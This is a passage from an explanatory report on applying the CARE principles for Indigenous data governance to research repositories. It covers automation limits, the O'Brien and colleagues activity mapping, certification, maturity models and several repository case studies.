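Dropping Nation A's 120 samples, 12% of the total, would skew the results because they all come from one stretch of the river. Losing 120 samples at random along the river would widen the margin of error by only about 7%. Suppose one species appears in 60 of Nation A's samples and in 44 of the other 880. It appears in 10.4% of the full dataset, but without Nation A's samples the figure falls to 5%, and the map has no data for the place where the fish is most common. The hydropower company might then plan a dam without knowing about Nation A's fishery.

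If Nation A refuses, the map will have the same gap, but Nation A will have weighed the risk itself. The consultancy can also mark the area as withheld, so that nobody takes the gap to mean there are no fish there.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadian health authorities collected data that included Métis citizens but had no way to identify them in their reporting. Henry and colleagues say this made the Métis "statistically invisible" and left their leaders without accurate data for decisions about their citizens' health.

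### How much software can do

Carroll and colleagues want a solution that is "simple and deliverable", even when machines handle the data, but they also say that CARE requires engagement with people. A system can meet both requirements if software delivers the question and people answer it, though some tasks are much easier to automate than others.

| Task | What software can do | What people still have to do |
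|---|---|---|
| Find the Indigenous records | Read the provenance field | Fill it in correctly |
| Find the decision point | Look up the contact and send the request | Keep the contact up to date |
| Apply standing terms | Release or hold back records | Set the terms, and state the purpose honestly |
| Judge a new use | Gather the documents | Discuss it and decide |
| Settle a dispute over authority | Hold back the data | Reach an agreement |
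| Keep a record | Log each request and answer | Check that users kept their promises |

Standing terms would save the most time. Nation A already allows research, so a university ecologist could get all 1,000 records immediately, and Nation A's data office would review only unusual requests.

Automating the judgement itself would be riskier. Hudson (2019) presented slides showing a draft points system in an early version of Ngā Tikanga Paihere, though the 2020 guidelines have no scores. The draft scored applicants out of four on whether they were "safe people", with up to two points for experience of Māori research topics and two for existing relationships with the communities concerned. The slides don't propose automatic approval, but if a program added up such points, skilled researchers could make up for having no relationships by scoring well elsewhere.

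Even a perfect messaging system would depend on somebody having time to reply. O'Brien and colleagues count at least 5,000 Indigenous groups and more than 3,000 data repositories worldwide. If every repository dealt separately with every group, there would be more than 15 million relationships. Requests have already overloaded some Indigenous experts, and automated requests, which are easy to send, could make this worse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest creating representative bodies that could deal with many repositories at once. This would reduce the load but move decisions further from the communities.

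In Sweden, there may be no suitable body to receive the request. The government wanted research data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" by 2026. Universities own the data their staff collect, so researchers can't guarantee that nobody will reuse what participants tell them, one of Cocq's interviewees said. Another interviewee thought people would probably refuse to take part if researchers shared the data. Some colleagues had already given up important projects because the rules on sensitive data were hard to navigate.

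The interviewees disagreed about who should hold the data. One wanted the data kept close to the participants. Another thought the data were safer at the university than at the Sámi Parliament, which had no procedures for storing them securely and, as Cocq notes, no mandate to take responsibility for research data. Five interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but the disagreement shows that better metadata won't always be enough to identify who decides.

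Cocq favours deciding case by case, with CARE as a common baseline. One of Cocq's interviewees considered a standard solution for all Sámi research "inadequate". Another interviewee suggested leaving the data with the university under a steering group with strong Sámi expertise. Software could send requests to such a group, although the university would still own the data.

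## Changing repositories and checking the result

Provenance fields, contact lists and access controls only help if a repository has the staff, rules and money to keep them working. The 2024 paper by O'Brien and colleagues gives the fullest guidance on this, and grew out of work that the Earth Science Information Partners (ESIP) had begun by 2021.

### How the guidance came about

The discussions ran for three years and involved about 40 people from ESIP, whose members come from more than 120 organisations, and 17 from the Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance, a research and policy group. They started with a list of several hundred things that repositories do. Collaboratory members then explained each CARE principle, and repository managers worked out which of their activities it affected. Finally, the two groups linked each activity to the parts of CARE it could serve. When they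 disagreed about a link, the Collaboratory's view prevailed.

O'Brien and colleagues report 47 activities with 122 links to CARE. The number of activities is slightly uncertain, because their list has 46 entries and the headings of their summary table add up to 48. They sort the activities into four groups: situational awareness (knowing what data the repository holds and whom they concern), outreach (communication with communities), protocols (the repository's policies and routine procedures), and technology (mostly software).

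| Links to | Situational awareness | Outreach | Protocols | Technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to control | 8 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 41 |
| Ethics | 8 | 2 | 11 | 17 | 38 |
| Responsibility | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Collective benefit | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 29 | 21 | 27 | 45 | 122 |

Authority to control has the most links, but 23 of its 41 concern recognising Indigenous rights and interests, which is less demanding than letting communities decide. Few links concern local governance, training for communities or repairing past injustice. A repository could therefore act on much of the list and still make most of the decisions itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that local governance, training and repairing past injustice may need more complex solutions than a repository can provide.

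The totals also depend on how the participants divided up the work. Attaching a Traditional Knowledge Label would probably have linked mainly to ethics if the participants had counted it as one activity. They split it into talking to the community, finding a metadata field and displaying the Label, and these smaller tasks linked to several principles.

A link means only that the participants considered an activity relevant to a principle. For example, giving Indigenous representatives seats on an advisory board has three links, and would have all three even if the repository ignored their advice. O'Brien and colleagues stress that they recorded discussions and did not survey repositories, so their numbers can't be used to estimate how many repositories follow CARE.

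### What a repository manager would have to do

O'Brien and colleagues advise managers to first check whether they already hold Indigenous data. A simple method is to compare the area each dataset covers with a map of Indigenous territories, such as Native Land Digital. Staff can also look for older deposits that came with a collection permit. Even at 15 minutes each, checking 2,000 datasets would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work, before the repository contacted anybody.

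The repository also needs rules for new deposits, or the backlog will keep growing. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to find out whether the data are Indigenous, which communities should have been involved and which agreements apply. The rules should also cover what happens if an agreement is missing. Requiring depositors to confirm that they have all the necessary agreements is easier, but it does little good if a depositor doesn't know that one was needed.

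Before contacting a community, staff should read what it has published, because many Indigenous Peoples have their own procedures for dealing with researchers. If the community has none, O'Brien and colleagues would prefer a group of repositories to send a joint letter with a short description of the data. In the letter, the repositories should ask whether the community is interested and whom to talk to.

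A specialised repository can appoint Indigenous advisers more easily. ELOKA, the Arctic data programme that hosts the Gwich'in atlas, has an advisory board made up entirely of Indigenous representatives. A repository with data from all over the world couldn't appoint someone from every people concerned, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it work with outside bodies that can run surveys and focus groups. They also want repositories to publish an analysis of how releasing data could help or harm communities, which many Earth science repositories have never done.

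O'Brien and colleagues think most of these activities won't fit into repositories' current budgets. Many repositories have little or nothing to spend on outreach, and they often have to raise money for training separately. O'Brien and colleagues call on the foundations, agencies and universities that fund repositories to pay for the changes. They also advise against expensive upgrades until a community asks for them. Waiting makes sense for software, but a repository can't postpone outreach in the same way, because a community that doesn't know the repository has its data won't ask for anything.

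Finally, a repository should plan for its own closure. If its funding ends, it may have to transfer Indigenous data to the community or to another repository that the community accepts. The new host may lack the access controls or metadata fields that the data depend on, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend building systems from parts that are easy to move. They also want repositories to consult the communities during planning, before an emergency.

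### Obstacles and certification

Researchers usually deposit data when a project is nearly over, too late for a repository to influence how they approached a community or what they promised it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that funders could require researchers to collaborate with Indigenous communities before they receive a grant. At present they consider this feasible only for data about a particular community, not for data that might interest many communities.

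There are also far too many Indigenous Peoples and repositories for one-to-one negotiation, and some repositories have only a few part-time staff. Detailed control over access to global satellite data is almost impossible. Software could partly solve these problems by finding the data that need attention. The Ocean Data and Information System, a UNESCO network, was working with Local Contexts on a prototype that would alert its partners when they might hold such data.

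Certification could give repositories a reason to spend money on CARE. A repository can apply for a certificate such as CoreTrustSeal to show that it is trustworthy, and reviewers from other repositories assess it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that certification left out the responsibilities CARE creates, although some of their recommendations overlap with certification requirements.

CoreTrustSeal (2025) has since issued new requirements for 2026 to 2028, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a summary by the Dutch data archive DANS, *CoreTrustSeal requirements updated following community feedback* (2025), most of the changes are minor, and the biggest concerns levels of curation and preservation. The summary does not mention CARE or Indigenous data. The CoreTrustSeal board also received suggestions for new topics, which it planned to explore over the following year. Until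 the requirements explicitly cover CARE, a certificate is evidence that a repository looks after its data well, but not that Indigenous Peoples have any say over that data.

### Measuring CARE

A maturity model is a set of indicators for judging how far data or an institution meets a set of principles. In 2018, a working group of the Research Data Alliance found thirteen methods for assessing FAIR, in use or in development. They relied on different interpretations and criteria, so their results were hard to compare. People from the projects behind these methods and others then agreed on a common framework.

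In their 2021 comment, Carroll and colleagues thought that a CARE model could take 18 months, as the FAIR model had. FAIR took eight years to go from conception in 2012 to a finished model in 2020. They hoped CARE could take four, finishing by 2022, "if all efficiencies were in place".

This was optimistic, because the FAIR group had thirteen methods to reconcile, whereas Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that there was no process for assessing whether a research project met CARE. In October 2025, Carroll and two colleagues were still presenting the CARE Data Maturity Model for feedback at SciDataCon, a conference on research data. They asked data practitioners whether the criteria and indicators were usable and how to turn them into a web tool. They promised news of the model's application and endorsement, but their abstract includes no trial results.

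The model's indicators cover an organisation's policies, practices, relationships and data infrastructure, and it comes with questions for self-assessment. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance was already recommending the model in July 2025 to communities without their own data rules, so people may be using it though its developers haven't finished it.

A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil has tried to make the model easier to score. Rezende, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Modelo de Maturidade de Dados Científicos de Pesquisa baseado nos Princípios CARE*, found that several of the original indicators offered guidance but no way to measure different levels of progress. Their Portuguese-language version divides each CARE principle into four categories and scores the indicators within them:

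- 0 (level C) if the institution has nothing in place
- 1 (level B) if work is under way
- 2 (level A) if the institution has fully implemented the item

The assessor then calculates a score for each principle. The four categories under authority to control are recognition of Indigenous rights, consent that people can revise or withdraw, materials for Indigenous governance, and Indigenous participation in research. Rezende and colleagues call the study preliminary and still have to test the instrument in real institutions.

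Graded levels would let a university track its progress, but a total can hide a serious gap. Suppose each of the four categories under authority to control had one indicator, for a maximum score of 8. A university with full marks in three categories but no consent procedure would score 6. So would a university with full marks in two categories and procedures under way in the other two. Comparing them would require the separate scores.

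Who does the scoring also matters. An institution assessing itself may award a 2 for consulting a community that felt ignored. A simple check would be to ask the community to score the same indicators, and to publish both sets of scores.

### Policies and working systems

CARE has spread quickly through official documents. The presenters at SciDataCon named three policies that it has informed:

- the Code of Ethics of the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies
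- UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science
- a Statement on Open Science by the Policy Partnership on Science, Technology and Innovation, a forum of Asia-Pacific governments

Endorsing CARE obliges an institution to do little. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing*, for example, advises databases to engage with CARE "where feasible". It recommends displaying permits and Biocultural Labels, involving Indigenous representatives in governance, and removing unethically obtained sequences. But it also insists on open access, including anonymous use of the data. A community can't approve or refuse a request if nobody knows who is making it, so databases that followed this advice would adopt the parts of CARE that leave access unchanged.

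Journals now have guidance as well. *Announcing the Guidelines for Indigenous Data Governance in Scholarly Publishing* (Giampoala, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) presents recommendations that over 100 people worked on for more than two years. Carroll, Hudson and Stall, who wrote the 2021 comment with two others, helped produce them. Journals should include Indigenous people as reviewers, credit communities properly and help Indigenous authors with publishing fees, according to the Udall Center's *New Guidelines Created for Publishing Indigenous Data*. The guidelines could be valuable because some editors have pressed researchers to deposit data against a tribe's wishes, but journals are free to ignore the recommendations.

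There are fewer examples of repositories that have changed how they work. One of the clearest is the Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, where Māori guardians decide on access. It had taken in 28 datasets when Te Aika and colleagues described it in 2023. They were reviewing the submission process, partly because staff still handled much of the metadata by hand. The repository shows that the approach can work on a small scale, but a collection with thousands of deposits a year would need far more automation or staff.

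The University of Minnesota's data repository has taken the more common approach of checking the data it already holds. Its team began to think seriously about Indigenous data in 2021, after receiving a dataset about animal locations, according to the team's SciDataCon abstract. *A scan of Indigenous data in an institutional data repository* (Zuniga, Marsolek and Hunt, 2025) describes a ten-week project in autumn 2024. Zuniga drew up search terms related to Indigenous data in Minnesota and recorded how far Indigenous people had consented to the public release of each dataset. The repository had no formal policy on Indigenous data at the time and relied on informal practices, such as asking for an agreement between the researcher and the tribal agency.

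The team published its method so that other repositories could copy it. In December 2025, the repository was still reviewing its processes and content against CARE, according to *An Evolving Approach to Supporting Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2025). This was more than four years after the dataset that started the work, which suggests that even a willing institution may change slowly.

A project on Indigenous language and culture at the University of Washington is testing changes in a working repository for qualitative data. Its main case is a collection of 460 files from Christopher Teuton, a Cherokee scholar, and Larry Shade. Littletree and Palmer (2026) explain in *Rethinking Data Stewardship through Indigenous Priorities* that the team adds a statement of significance for the whole study and, for each file, fields that record the relationships behind it. The metadata draw on the 2025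 IEEE provenance standard and the Local Contexts tags.

Littletree and Palmer also report that many things "can't be assumed", and they put question marks after tribal authority to control, privacy as a priority, and trust. They warn that a "new protectionism" could be an unintended consequence. Carroll and colleagues similarly fear that Indigenous data could end up excluded. A repository that locked every Indigenous file by default might frustrate a Cherokee scholar who wanted people to hear the recordings.

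These projects are too few and too different to show how common such changes are. Rezende and colleagues likewise conclude that evidence of institutions building CARE into how they manage data is still limited.

### CARE beyond Indigenous data

Some people have begun applying CARE to other groups, although Carroll and colleagues had advised them to wait. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance notes this interest and cites *Extending the CARE Principles* (Suchikova and Nazarovets, 2025), which applies CARE to data about vulnerable communities in wartime and humanitarian crises. It also cites a 2021 *Nature* article about poor practice in genetic research on Europe's Roma.

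In a war, a dataset that reveals where displaced families are sheltering can endanger all of them, including those who never took part in the survey. Individual consent doesn't protect those who weren't surveyed, so there is a good case for considering the group as a whole, as CARE does. O'Brien and colleagues add that CARE could serve as a model for groups that share Indigenous Peoples' concerns but lack their political standing. Access controls and other features that a repository builds for CARE would probably be useful to these groups too, which makes the features easier to justify.

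Trainers and data services are also considering wider uses of CARE. In May 2026, SciLifeLab's session *CARE Principles* covered which parts of CARE could apply to other kinds of research. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes CARE as guidance for data about "Indigenous and marginalised communities", although the principles were written only for Indigenous data. If descriptions like this become standard, institutions could claim to follow CARE without dealing with any Indigenous people. The alliance restated the original purpose of CARE in its 2025 communiqué.

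Collective benefit and ethics are fairly easy to apply to groups other than Indigenous Peoples, but authority to control is much harder. Many Indigenous Peoples have governments, councils or research codes, and the United Nations Declaration supports their claim to decide. Refugees living in several countries may have no body that can accept or refuse a request for all of them. Carroll and colleagues recognized this problem in 2021 and made the wider use of CARE with FAIR depend on whether software could identify and contact a decision point. Without a decision point, a group would get the ethical parts of CARE while the institution holding its data kept control.
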